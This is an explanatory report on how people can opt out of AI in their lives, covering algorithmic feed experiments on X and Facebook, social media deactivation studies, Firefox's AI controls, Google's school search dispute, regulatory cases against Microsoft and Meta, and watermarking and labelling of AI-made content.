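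Moving to the ranked feed shifted several political attitudes by roughly 0.1 standard deviations, according to Costa in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* In a line of 100 people ordered from least to most conservative, a shift of that size would move the middle person about four places. People gave more priority to inflation, immigration and crime. They became more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and to express pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine. They did not become more likely to call themselves Republicans, or more hostile to the other party.

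In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the journalism professor Ramón Salaverría explains that the shift was relatively small among people who began as progressives. The users who became more conservative were mainly conservatives and independents.

To find out why, the researchers analysed more than 260,000 posts from both feeds. The ranked feed gave more prominence to conservative posts and less to traditional news media. The data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi thinks this was a by-product of ranking for engagement, because the most engaging political posts on X at the time were conservative. The angry post in the earlier scoring example would also rise because of the engagement it attracts, whatever its author's politics. On another platform or in another country, the same ranking method could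 favour the left.

### What remains after switching off

Leaving X's ranked feed did not produce a comparable shift back. The researchers attribute this to the activist accounts that people had already followed. Switching off the ranking stops it from selecting new posts, but people still see posts from accounts they followed while it was on.

To deal with this lasting influence, an exit would need to do more than change the order of posts. A platform could list the accounts someone began following after seeing them in recommendations, and offer to remove them all at once. People would keep some of these accounts, since they may be glad to have found them. Neither Article 38 nor the Dutch order requires such a tool. China's right to delete tags comes closer, but it covers the provider's record of a person's interests, not the accounts the person follows.

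The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The experiment compared people who had previously used different feeds. It did not move the same people onto the ranked feed and then off it, so it didn't directly observe the effect outlasting the switch. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that personality or stronger political leanings may have influenced both people's original choice of feed and their response to the change. Perhaps those who had avoided the ranked feed were more easily influenced by it.

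Seven weeks may also be too short to detect a slow reversal. If the effect of ranking halved every six months after a person left, it would have fallen by only about 17 percent after seven weeks, so a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would have shrunk by less than 0.02. Even if the researchers had split all 5,000 people into just two groups, chance alone would often have produced a difference of about 0.03. They could therefore have missed a reversal that would be nearly complete after a few years. The Facebook and Instagram experiment lasted almost twice as long, but the effect would still have fallen by only about 29 percent in three months.

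Most of the effect of chatbot persuasion disappeared within a year, which gives this objection some support. But participants in that research had a conversation with a chatbot and then stopped, while someone who still follows political activists keeps seeing their posts. The effect of ranking would fade in the same way only if people unfollowed the accounts, ignored them or tired of them.

A better experiment would put people on a ranked feed for several weeks, switch it off, and survey them a year later. Half of them could also unfollow the accounts they had followed while the ranked feed was on, which would show how much those accounts matter. As the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán notes, nobody yet knows whether the effect grows or fades in the long term. For now, people who switch off a ranked feed should not expect their views to return within weeks to what they would have been without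 it.

### When the unranked feed is worse

Ranking can also remove things that people would rather not see. The best evidence is the increase in untrustworthy sources in the Facebook and Instagram experiment. A chronological feed also favours whoever posts most often. Someone might follow 200 friends who each post once a day and five news accounts that each post 40 times. Half of their feed would come from the news accounts, and a friend's wedding announcement could easily get lost among the headlines.

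This is a good argument against making everyone use a chronological feed, but a weak one against letting people choose it. Ranking also doesn't reliably improve quality, since on X it pushed traditional news down. Platforms could solve much of the problem without profiling, for example by filtering out known hoaxes for everyone or limiting how many posts in a row come from one account. But Article 38 sets only a minimum, and a company that wants people to return to the ranked feed has little reason to improve the alternative.

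Many people may want both kinds of feed at different times, as the SwitchTube users did. The Dutch order suits them because it keeps their choice until they change it. It is less useful to people who want to commit in advance to staying off the ranked feed, since they can return to it in a couple of taps. A waiting period before they could switch back might help, as it does with bank blocks on gambling. But Article 27(3) lets users change their option at any time, so a platform could probably offer the delay only to people who asked for it.

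## Leaving a social media platform altogether

People who dislike a platform's feed, ranked or not, can leave the platform, but they also lose things they may have wanted to keep, such as news and their friends' posts. Economists have studied the effects of leaving by paying people to deactivate their accounts, which hides an account from everyone until its owner logs in again.

### Four weeks without Facebook

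In the autumn of 2018, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) recruited 2,897 Facebook users and paid a randomly chosen group of them to stay off the site for the four weeks before the US midterm elections. Leaving freed about an hour a day for the average person. According to *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, those who left spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family.

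The well-being of people who left the platform improved, and they became less polarised, but they knew less about recent news. The gap between the two parties' supporters on political issues shrank by 0.10 standard deviations, about as much as X's ranked feed shifted its users' attitudes.

People who had been paid to give up Facebook still used it less than the control group after the payments stopped, and they wanted less money to give it up again. A weaker habit would explain both changes, and so would finding that life without Facebook was better than expected. Either way, people who have never tried leaving probably overestimate how much they would lose by it.

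### The 2020 election experiments

Two much larger experiments followed before the 2020 presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27 percent of each group $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The rest received $25 to stay off for the first week only, so the results show the effect of five extra weeks. Everyone could still use WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta paid for the research and some of its staff took part, but it had no power to block the results.

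The surveys asked how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) reports that leaving Facebook improved an index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, which missed the study's threshold for statistical significance. Both effects are very small. A randomly chosen person who had left Facebook would be in a better emotional state than a randomly chosen person who had stayed about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if leaving had no effect. For the average psychological intervention, with an effect of 0.27 standard deviations, the figure would be about 58 percent.

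Some people may feel worse after leaving. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* reports an experiment in which people who restricted their social media use became more mindful but also had more negative emotions. Those who restricted digital media more generally felt less lonely and less stressed.

The gains may have been small partly because people swapped one app for another. People who left Facebook spent most of the freed time on other phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on them. Those who left Facebook spent about eight more minutes a day on social apps such as YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat, and about two more on Instagram. The 2018 study missed much of this because it relied on people's own accounts of how they spent their time. As with phone limits, leaving one ranked feed can mean moving to another, so coverage is low.

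Once again, leaving Facebook made people less informed. Their scores for recognising recent news events fell by about a fifth of the gap between people with and without a college degree. For example, fewer of them knew that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. They were less likely to believe some false stories, including one about millions of fraudulent ballots, but their overall improvement at spotting misinformation could have been due to chance.

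The fall in polarisation did not clearly recur. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations on each platform, which could be due to chance. Even if the effect is real, it would undo only about a year and a half of the growth in American partisan hostility since 1978. Allcott and colleagues suggest that a presidential campaign reaches people through so many sources that removing one changes little. Leaving Facebook may have reduced Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote among participants by about 1.2 percentage points. This result narrowly missed the significance threshold, and it is hard to trust because opinions of Trump barely changed.

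The change in habits was clearer. From the end of the payments to late December, people who had left Facebook spent 23 percent less time on it than the control group, and those who had left Instagram spent 15 percent less time there.

### Paid volunteers and people who simply leave

About one in 530 of the people invited to the Facebook study ended up in the final sample. Meta showed the invitation to 10.6 million users, of whom 673,388 clicked on it and 52,821 agreed to join and to deactivate their accounts. The researchers weighted the sample to match Facebook's users by race, party, education and activity, but weighting cannot fully account for how much a person would miss the site.

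Anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave had dropped out, so the sample lacked the people with the most to lose. The average user might therefore gain less from leaving than these volunteers did. People who leave unprompted might gain more, because something such as a quarrel or a run of sleepless nights probably drove them to it. But their mood might have recovered anyway, just as gambling often eases after people self-exclude when it is at its worst. Comparing people who leave with people who stay would not settle this, because when the researchers tried standard non-experimental methods on their own data, the direction of the errors was unpredictable.

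I would be wrong to treat a paid break as a full departure, too.

Participants knew that their accounts and contacts would still be there after the election, whereas someone who leaves for good may gradually lose touch with people. These studies also cover only Americans. In *Testing the causal impact of social media reduction around the globe*, Robertson, Barrie and colleagues plan a two-week experiment with more than 8,000 people in 23 countries.

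### The collective trap

All these experiments removed a few people from a platform while their friends stayed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much money they would want for leaving if their friends left too. Students chose between keeping their account and giving it up for four weeks in exchange for various payments. A computer then drew an offer, and a student chosen for the study would receive that amount for giving up their account if it exceeded their minimum. Exaggerating that minimum would not have raised the payment and could have lost them a deal they wanted.

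The table gives the average answers of 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

| For four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving after other participating students have also been offered money to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participating students leaving, oneself included | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The economists call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, although they would prefer that nobody did. Suppose a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user. Since that user would pay $24 to have such a campus, using TikTok alongside everyone else is worth −$24. Quitting while everyone else stays is $55 worse, or −$79.

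An individual right to leave lets this student exchange a loss of $24 for a loss of $79. Making the exit quick and free of obstructive design wouldn't change either number, because the loss comes from the friends who stay. Among users who wished the platforms didn't exist, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, given by 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok.

Users disagree a lot, which the averages don't show. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would pay for a joint exit, but many others want the platforms to stay. The answers also depend on the question. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists, reports that only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it. Perhaps some people would welcome a month's break on campus but not the end of TikTok.

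Selection is also a problem here, since only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part. But among the Instagram users who refused, 39 percent said they would prefer a world without Instagram. General dislike of technology companies doesn't explain the results, because students given the same choices about map apps wanted to keep them, for themselves and for everyone else.

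### Leaving together

Friends who agreed to leave at the same time would each avoid being the only one missing. The middle row of the table suggests that an agreement alone would not hold. The economists told students to expect 90 percent of participants to comply, yet the average TikTok user still wanted $39 to join them. Each student would gain by staying while the others left, so members of a group that quit on a promise could return one by one.

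A conditional pledge with a lock might work better. Nobody would leave until, say, two thirds of a group had signed, and then the platform would close the signers' accounts for a month. This would apply the fixed exclusion period of a gambling register to a group of friends, and anyone who didn't sign would keep their account. School phone rules already take pupils off their phones together for part of the day, though pupils have no choice about it. By early 2026, 34 American states had such restrictions or bans.

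Some of the economists founded a company, Nomo, which works with businesses such as large retailers to encourage groups to take breaks from social media together. This gives them a commercial interest in group exit, though they acknowledge that nobody knows whether such schemes will become popular.

### Keeping contacts after leaving

Another approach is to reduce what people lose when they leave a platform on their own. Data portability, already a right under EU data protection law, lets them take a copy of their data, such as photos and posts, to another service. However, their friends remain on the old platform.

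Interoperability addresses that loss by requiring services to exchange messages and posts, as email providers do. Someone could leave Instagram, join a small service with a chronological feed, and still see a cousin's pictures and comment on them. In the earlier example, this would raise the value of leaving alone from −$79. If it rose above −$24, the average student would leave without waiting for anyone else. Interoperability would also let people keep up with friends without the company's ranking, which deactivation can't do.

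It would probably help less on TikTok, where the ranking system picks many of the videos from strangers' posts. A student who missed those videos would still be left out of conversations about them. Friends might also object to their posts reaching a company they hadn't chosen.

Platforms have reasons to resist changes that would make leaving easier. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can gain users by making life worse for non-users, and give the examples of TikTok hiding comments and X hiding full threads from people without accounts. Requiring platforms to show comments and threads to everyone would be simpler than full interoperability. In the United States, the ACCESS Act would require online communication services to work together, but it was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, and earlier versions had failed. Breaking up large companies wouldn't necessarily help,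 since smaller platforms could each create their own trap.

### How much of the effect comes from AI

Deactivation removes friends' posts, news and advertisements along with the AI ranking, so its effects can't be attributed to AI alone. The drop in news knowledge, for instance, probably comes more from losing the news than from losing the ranking. Meta's 2020 research project also included the experiment that changed only the order of the feed, and neither that change nor deactivation clearly altered polarisation. The two experiments used different samples and lasted for different periods, so subtracting one result from the other wouldn't isolate the effect of ranking. A better test would randomly assign people from one sample to a ranked feed, a chronological feed or no account.

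*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) provides more direct evidence from an experiment that recruited 625 people. One group received an $80 bonus for giving up AI, equal to two weeks at the study's rate of $40 a week, and the control group received one day's pay. The researchers chose the sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, five times the emotional effect of leaving Facebook. Studies of this size can easily miss small effects, and those they do detect often look larger than they are.

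Giving up AI doesn't cut people off from their friends' posts, as leaving Facebook does, so this result is easier to attribute to AI than the effects of leaving Facebook are. Giving up AI may even lead people to see more of their friends. Someone who can't ask a chatbot how to fix a spreadsheet may ask a colleague instead, and the two may end up spending time together.

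## Switching off AI features in browsers, search and messaging

Giving up AI is harder when it is built into software people need for other things. Browsers, search engines and messaging apps now often come with AI features switched on. An off switch lets people keep using the product without the AI. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, built one of the clearest examples, but hardly anyone used it.

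### The Firefox switch

Anthony Enzor-DeMeo became Mozilla's chief executive in December 2025. In a first post as chief executive, quoted in BetaNews' *Mozilla has a new CEO*, Enzor-DeMeo promised that AI would be "something people can easily turn off" and that Firefox would become "a modern AI browser". Users mostly noticed the plan for an AI browser. According to TechSpot's *Firefox will add an AI "kill switch" after community pushback*, an open letter argued that instead of AI, Firefox needed leaders who listened to its users. Within three days, Mozilla had promised a single button to disable all the new features. Techzine's *Mozilla tries to quell turmoil, promises AI ‘kill switch’* reports that Mozilla's developers were already calling this the "kill switch".

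Firefox 148, released on 24 February 2026, added a switch for turning off AI features, called AI Controls. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* lists the five features it covered at launch: web page translation, descriptions of images in PDFs, suggested names for tab groups, previews of a page's key points before the user opens it, and a chatbot in the sidebar.

Each feature has three settings. "Available" means users can see it, but it doesn't run until they opt in. "Enabled" means they have opted in. "Blocked" hides the feature and deletes any AI model Firefox downloaded to run it. A master switch blocks all five features, along with any that Mozilla adds later, and stops the pop-ups that advertise them. Users can still make exceptions, such as translation.

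These choices survive updates, so the switch holds well against the company. It doesn't hold against the user, who can reverse it in seconds.

Firefox's switch for blocking AI features doesn't affect websites, search engines or extensions that use outside AI services, according to Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*. Someone who blocks everything in Firefox can still search Google for a headache remedy and find an AI summary at the top of the page. The switch also exists only in the desktop version.

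Early testers of Firefox's AI controls criticized the design. In *Try out AI controls in Firefox (Nightly)*, a discussion that a Firefox product manager opened in February 2026, one user objected to a "scare screen" that asked people to confirm they wanted to block AI, and called it a dark pattern. Others found it confusing that they had to turn a block on to turn AI off. Several thought the features should have been off by default.

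### Is translation AI?

Mozilla had to decide what counted as AI before it could build a switch to turn it off in Firefox. It acknowledges in *How to turn off AI features in Firefox* that "AI is a broad term." The switch covers generative AI, which produces new text or images, but not older machine learning that classifies, ranks or personalises.

Translation is hard to place on either side of that line. Mozilla's help page describes it as generative AI and lists it among the features the switch controls. But Enzor-DeMeo (2026), in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, calls translation machine learning and contrasts it with features closer to generative AI, which people were more likely to turn off. Both descriptions can be true, because generative AI is a branch of machine learning, but most users would learn little from them. One tester asked why Mozilla had made translation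 an AI feature, since websites could be translated long before that. Another quickly disabled everything except translation.

Mozilla's switch covers translation but not ranking, which is the wrong division for someone who wants to leave AI mediation, because both are forms of it. Translation software produces every word the reader sees, and a bad translation can reverse what a politician said. Ranking software determines which pages people are likely to read, even though it produces no words. It would be better to sort features by what they do to information, such as selecting or summarising it, than by the technique behind them. Engineers can replace the technique without users noticing, and a company could exempt a feature from the switch just by describing it as traditional machine learning.

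### Why so few people used it

Enzor-DeMeo reports that in the months after the launch, about 1 percent of Firefox users turned AI off completely and 3 percent turned off particular features. Firefox has around 200 million monthly users, according to The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it*. One percent would be 2 million people, more than three times the number on Gamstop's register, though the real figure is probably lower because phone users don't have the switch.

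The simplest explanation is that everyone else is content, or at least finds features such as translation useful enough to keep, though people also often keep defaults they don't much like. The technologist Anil Dash (2025) recalls that twenty years ago millions of people used Internet Explorer, a buggy and insecure browser, because it came with their computers.

Many users may not know about the switch, which is in a settings panel they have little reason to open. Others may know about it and not bother, which is reasonable because an "available" feature in Firefox doesn't run until someone opts in. A person who never clicks on the chatbot already gets most of the benefit of blocking it. Some of the keenest opponents of AI had probably already left, as several testers said they were moving to LibreWolf, a rival browser without AI features.

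Enzor-DeMeo's interpretation is that having a way out matters even to people who don't take it. This is plausible because tenants value a fire escape they have never used, and by Hirschman's reasoning a company has to take more care over features its users can easily drop. But it is also the most flattering interpretation for Mozilla, and nobody has measured how much people value the switch.

A little arithmetic shows why the 1 percent can't settle the matter:

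uptake = share who know of the switch × share of those who want to use it × share of those who get round to it

If 10 percent of users know about the switch, 20 percent of those want to use it and half of those who want to use it do, uptake is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50, or 1 percent. Uptake is also 1 percent if 80 percent know about the switch, 2.5 percent of those want to use it and half of those who want to use it do. Assuming that people who know about the switch are typical of all users, one user in five wants AI off in the first example and one in forty in the second.

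Mozilla could run an experiment to find out why more people don't block AI. It would randomly assign users to three groups: one would see a message explaining where the switch is, one would be asked to choose on the spot, with neither option preselected, and one would see nothing new. If the message alone led many more people to block AI, the main obstacle was ignorance. If only the on-the-spot choice did, the main obstacle was effort. If neither made much difference, most people are content or indifferent. A large effect would not be surprising, since nearly nine in ten people set phone limits when a survey guided them through it.

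To measure the value of an unused option, researchers could ask Firefox users who haven't turned off the AI features how much money they would want for using a version without the switch for a month, and then pay some of them to do it. If most people asked for nothing, the option would be worth little to them.

### Off, hidden or merely unused

Other companies' products offer less control than Firefox's switch, or spread the same control over many settings. An AI feature that is off doesn't run, but a hidden one may still run without appearing on the screen. An unused feature stays in view, and the user has to keep ignoring it.

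| Product | What a user can do | Result | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Use one switch for all listed features | Off | Through updates, until the user changes it |
| Google Search | Add "-ai" to a search or use the Web filter | Hidden | One search, unless the user makes the filter the default |
| Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint | Untick a box in each program | Off in that program, on that device | Until the user or an update changes it |
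| Meta AI in WhatsApp | Ignore the button or delete the chat with the assistant | Unused | The button stays |
| DuckDuckGo | Turn AI features off in the settings | Off | Until the browser loses the saved settings |

Users cannot turn off AI Overviews, Google's search summaries. Corbett (2026), in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It*, describes two ways to avoid them. Adding "-ai" to a search excludes the term "AI" and also removes the summary, but people have to type it every time, and it doesn't work for searches about AI. The Web filter shows mainly links, and Chrome users can make it their default by pasting a line of code into the settings. Corbett did this and lost the top news stories, the Wikipedia summaries and the ability to use the search bar as a calculator.

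Those losses arise only because Google offers no setting that removes just the AI summary, much as YouTube's viewers have to give up their history to avoid profiled recommendations. An academic writing in CNA's *I don’t want AI in my online search* (2026) says the obstacle isn't technical. *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google has begun to let websites opt out of its AI search features, a control that the websites' readers lack.

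Microsoft lets people turn off its assistant, Copilot, but Morgan's *How to remove AI from your life*, a guide from the British consumer organisation Which?, explains that the setting covers only one program on one device. Someone who uses Word, Excel and PowerPoint on a laptop and a desktop has to untick six boxes. On a work or school account, the option may not appear at all. People can uninstall the separate Copilot app in Windows like any other, but in 2025 Microsoft announced that it would automatically install another Copilot app on many computers that already had its Office programs.

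When Meta brought its assistant to WhatsApp in Europe in 2025, it gave users no way to remove its button. WhatsApp did add a privacy setting that stops people in a chat from using its messages with Meta AI. The setting is unusual because it restricts what other people can do with AI. This reduces indirect influence a little, although anyone in the chat can still copy a message into another chatbot.

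DuckDuckGo, a small search engine, makes its AI features optional, though software still ranks its links. Singh (2026), in *The next premium feature in tech might be the absence of AI*, notes that Google Search once recommended DuckDuckGo to a user who wanted to search without AI.

The best switches for turning off AI features reach few people. When Mozilla announced a one-click switch for Firefox, PhoneArena's *Firefox is getting an upgrade you'll definitely wish your default browser had* found no equivalent in Chrome. Firefox has just over 2 percent of the browser market, while Chrome has about 70 percent.

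### Schools that wanted search without AI

A dispute between Google and American schools shows how a company can let people turn off AI and still make them reluctant to do so. In August 2026, Google turned on its chatbot, Gemini, for many school pupils. In September, New York's mayor announced a one-year ban on most AI programs in the city's schools, according to *NYC schools’ standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search* (Gould, 2026). Los Angeles introduced its own restrictions.

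On 3 November Google announced that its AI tools would be off in school accounts until administrators turned them on. But schools that left them off would also lose Google Search, according to ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026). NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026) reports that Jodi Carreon, who runs a parents' group that wants less technology in classrooms, was excited when she first read that schools could turn the AI off. Merod's *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (2026) reports that Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, called the plan an attempt to "hold school districts hostage".

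Google replied that it was giving schools "more choice, not less" and promised that AI in school searches would guide pupils through a problem step by step instead of handing them the answer. Tangermann (2026), in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*, points out that this doesn't answer the request for search without AI. Better tutoring may well be good for pupils, but a school that has decided against AI still has to give up a search engine to avoid it.

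Los Angeles instead used another company's app to block the AI summaries while keeping the search results. The district made no formal announcement, and the change surprised parents and pupils, according to PBS News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026). Such a block needs no permission from Google, but Google could break it by redesigning the page. The district also opted out on the pupils' behalf without giving them a say.

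### Regulators and compulsory AI

Regulators have examined AI that companies add to existing products, but mainly as a question of price or competition. The largest case concerns Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel. According to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*, Microsoft added Copilot to its personal and family plans and raised the price; in Australia, the personal plan rose by A$50 to A$159 a year.

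Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Microsoft in October 2025. Its *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365* alleges that the company told about 2.7 million subscribers to cancel or accept a new plan that included Copilot and cost more. A "Classic" plan without Copilot was still on sale at the old price, but subscribers saw it only after they had clicked "Cancel subscription". The case is a good warning against treating low uptake of an opt-out as consent, because subscribers who wanted to keep Word had good reason not to click that button, even though the Classic plan would have saved them money.

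Microsoft apologised and offered refunds ten days after the regulator sued (Dudley-Nicholson, *Microsoft offers refunds to 3 million Australians after AI subscription confusion*). But it is fighting the case and had filed its defence by July 2026, according to Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026). Britain's regulator opened a similar investigation on 27 July and expects to give an update by the end of the year (CMA, *Microsoft consumer protection enforcement case*, 2026).

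Both cases depend on what Microsoft told its customers. If the regulators win, companies that sell a version without AI would have to tell customers about it, but the rulings would not require companies to offer such a version.

Competition law can work against people who want less AI. In July 2025 Italy's competition authority began investigating whether Meta had abused its market power by adding its AI assistant to WhatsApp without users requesting it. That December it ordered Meta to suspend terms that shut rival chatbots out of the app. The order was a sensible way to protect competitors, but it lets users choose between assistants without letting them remove assistants altogether.

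### One signal for every service

Even if every product had a good switch, people would have to find each one and check it again after updates. They could avoid this if their browser or phone sent every service the same signal that they didn't want AI, and the services had to comply. Three American schemes show what makes such a request work.

The National Do Not Call Registry opened in 2003. People enter their phone number once, for free, and telemarketers must remove it from their lists. The registry held more than 50 million numbers before enforcement began that October, and more than 250 million by 2024. An illegal call can cost a company over $50,000. The registry doesn't cover political calls, charities or surveys, and fraudsters ignore it. People still made about 2 million complaints in 2024, down from roughly 7 million in 2017.

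Do Not Track was a similar request to websites. From 2011, browsers could add the line "DNT: 1" to each page request to ask the site not to track the user. No American law required sites to obey, and most didn't, so the signal had almost no effect. In 2012 Microsoft turned it on by default in Internet Explorer. Advertisers could then argue for ignoring it because it no longer showed what the user had chosen. The group writing the standard closed in 2019 without agreement from the industry. In a 2018 survey by DuckDuckGo, about 23 percent of American adults said they had turned the signal on, a far higher uptake than that of Firefox's AI switch.

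Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, is technically almost the same, but California and several other states require companies to treat it as a legal request not to sell or share personal data. It sends the line "Sec-GPC: 1", and its developers say it reaches more than 50 million people. The cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 in a case partly about ignoring the signal, and the retailer Tractor Supply paid $1.35 million in 2025 in another such case. From January 2027, California will also require browsers to offer such a setting.

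Legal force explains most of the contrast between the two web signals, but it also matters whether people can see violations. People know a telemarketer has ignored the register when they get the call, but they can't see a website selling their data, so regulators have to look for violations themselves. Violations of a "no AI" signal would be only partly visible. Anyone would notice an unwanted summary or chatbot, but few would notice that a company was still personalising their search results.

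An opt-out signal would also work for people who never log in, unlike an AI register modelled on gambling registers, because the browser can send the signal with every request.

### What "no AI" would have to mean

A "no AI" signal would need separate settings for different features. Global Privacy Control can be a single yes or no because the law defines the sale and sharing of data. "No AI" has no legal definition, and taken literally it would switch off spam filters. One user might refuse summaries and chatbots but accept translation and personalised ranking, while another might refuse everything except image descriptions, which blind people rely on.

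The rule would also have to specify what a service shows instead of the AI feature. For search this is easy, because the links are already there. A customer service page that consists only of a chatbot has no alternative to show, so the rule would have to require a phone number or a form, much as Neuchâtel's constitution requires public offices to keep a human being reachable. The rule would have to forbid retaliation too. Otherwise a company could respond to the signal by withdrawing the whole service, as Google did with the schools, or could charge more for a version without AI.

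Some conflicts between a general refusal of AI and a later request should be settled in advance. If a person who has refused AI clicks "translate this page", the click should probably allow translation of that page without cancelling the general refusal. Firefox's exceptions already work this way. Anyone who wants to commit in advance could ask for a refusal setting that stays locked for a month.

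Experience with Do Not Track suggests that the opt-out signal should be off until someone turns it on, or at least until the browser has asked them. This would leave out people who never answer. But companies could easily dismiss a signal sent automatically for everyone, unless the law required them to obey it.

A signal to a company cannot deal with content that other people make using AI. If a friend posts a generated picture, removing it requires a filter that can recognise such pictures. Software on the user's own device would also need a separate control, since it may never contact a service that could receive the signal.

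### On by default

Companies have a reasonable case for switching AI on without asking. People can't want a feature they have never seen, and few search the settings for one. If image descriptions were off by default, many blind users might never learn that they existed. Many people also want AI. About half of American adults now use AI chatbots, up from a third two years earlier, according to Pew Research Center figures that Enzor-DeMeo cites. One participant in the Firefox discussion said the only reason they didn't use Firefox as their main browser was that it had too little AI.

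The same inertia undermines the argument. If people leave useful features off because they never open the settings, they will leave unwanted ones on for the same reason, so the company can't cite low opt-out rates as approval. In the same Pew survey, 59 percent of Americans were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Companies also have a commercial motive. In *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026), a critic of educational technology said that Google's policy for schools made sense as business but not as a way to help pupils learn.

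Some Firefox testers suggested asking people once, when they first open the product, whether they want AI features. This would show people that they have a choice without making it for them. The objection is that people tire of such questions and click whatever makes them go away, as they do with cookie banners. So it makes sense to interrupt people only about features that run automatically, such as search summaries. A translate button can reasonably be there from the start because it does nothing until someone presses it.

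## Filtering out AI-made text, images and video

A filter for other people's AI-made posts can hide only what someone has labelled or what software can recognise. In tests, even the best platforms have failed to label about a third of AI-made posts.

### How anyone can tell

The simplest method is to have people tick a box when they upload something made by AI, so that the platform can label it. This depends on uploaders being honest and remembering to tick the box. Capterra's *Should Marketers Label AI-Generated Content on Social Media?* reports a survey of more than 1,600 marketers in which the average company used generative AI for 39 percent of its social media content, but fewer than a third consistently labelled it. Spammers who earn money by passing off fake pictures as real have even less reason to disclose them.

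Provenance data comes from the program that makes a picture, not from the person who uploads it. The program attaches a signed note to the file, usually in a format called Content Credentials, which the industry coalition C2PA maintains. The signature makes the note hard to forge, but taking a screenshot or converting the file to another format can remove it.

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. Google's SynthID, which OpenAI has also adopted, hides a signal in pictures, sound and video. The association of European public broadcasters reports that heavy compression or editing can defeat SynthID, and that it went undetected in a photo of a screen showing a Google-made image (EBU, 2026).

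A company can hide a watermark in a text's choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the company's method for its chatbot, Claude. A language model writes one word at a time and often has several equally good candidates, such as "overcast" and "grey" in a sentence about the weather. Normally it chooses between them using a random number. With a watermark, it uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can check whether the words fit the pattern it produces.

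A simplified example shows why watermarks are easier to detect in longer text. Suppose ordinary text agrees with the key at half of these choices, and watermarked text at 70 percent. In a short comment with 20 such choices, watermarked text would typically have 14 matches, but ordinary text would have at least 14 by chance about 6 percent of the time. In an essay with 200 choices, watermarked text would typically have 140 matches, and ordinary text would have that many or more less than once in ten million times.

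Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, says that watermarks harm quality only in very short texts, and that the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150 words (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Many social media posts are shorter than that. Factual passages are also harder to watermark because the model has few alternative wordings to choose from, and a complete rewrite removes the watermark.

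Statistical detectors work without help from the company that made the AI. They look for patterns that are more common in AI output than in human work, such as phrases that AI overuses. Their results vary widely. Elite Content Marketer, a marketing site, cites an independent test in which GPTZero caught 26 percent of AI texts and Copyleaks caught 64.8 percent. Turnitin, which many universities use, gives no score for texts under 300 words. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported in June 2026 that another detector, Pangram, often misclassifies AI-written verse. These weaknesses are a bigger problem for a filter that judges millions of short posts without human review than for a teacher who can talk to a suspected student.

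### How much gets a label

Indicator has twice tested whether platforms label AI content. In autumn 2025, it published 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third (Indicator). In March 2026, it repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

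Whether platforms labelled a file depended largely on which AI tool had made it. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Meta didn't seem to be adding Content Credentials to pictures from its own AI website, although it helps to run the coalition behind them. The results for OpenAI's files show that the method can work when the AI company marks its files and the platform uses those marks to label them. But the audit used tools from three large companies that had promised to mark their output. Platforms probably label a smaller share of all AI content, since people can also use tools that add no marks.

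The research group AI Forensics examined search results on TikTok and Instagram. In 2025, about half of the TikTok posts with AI imagery carried a label, compared with 23 percent on Instagram, though the Instagram figure is based on only 13 posts.

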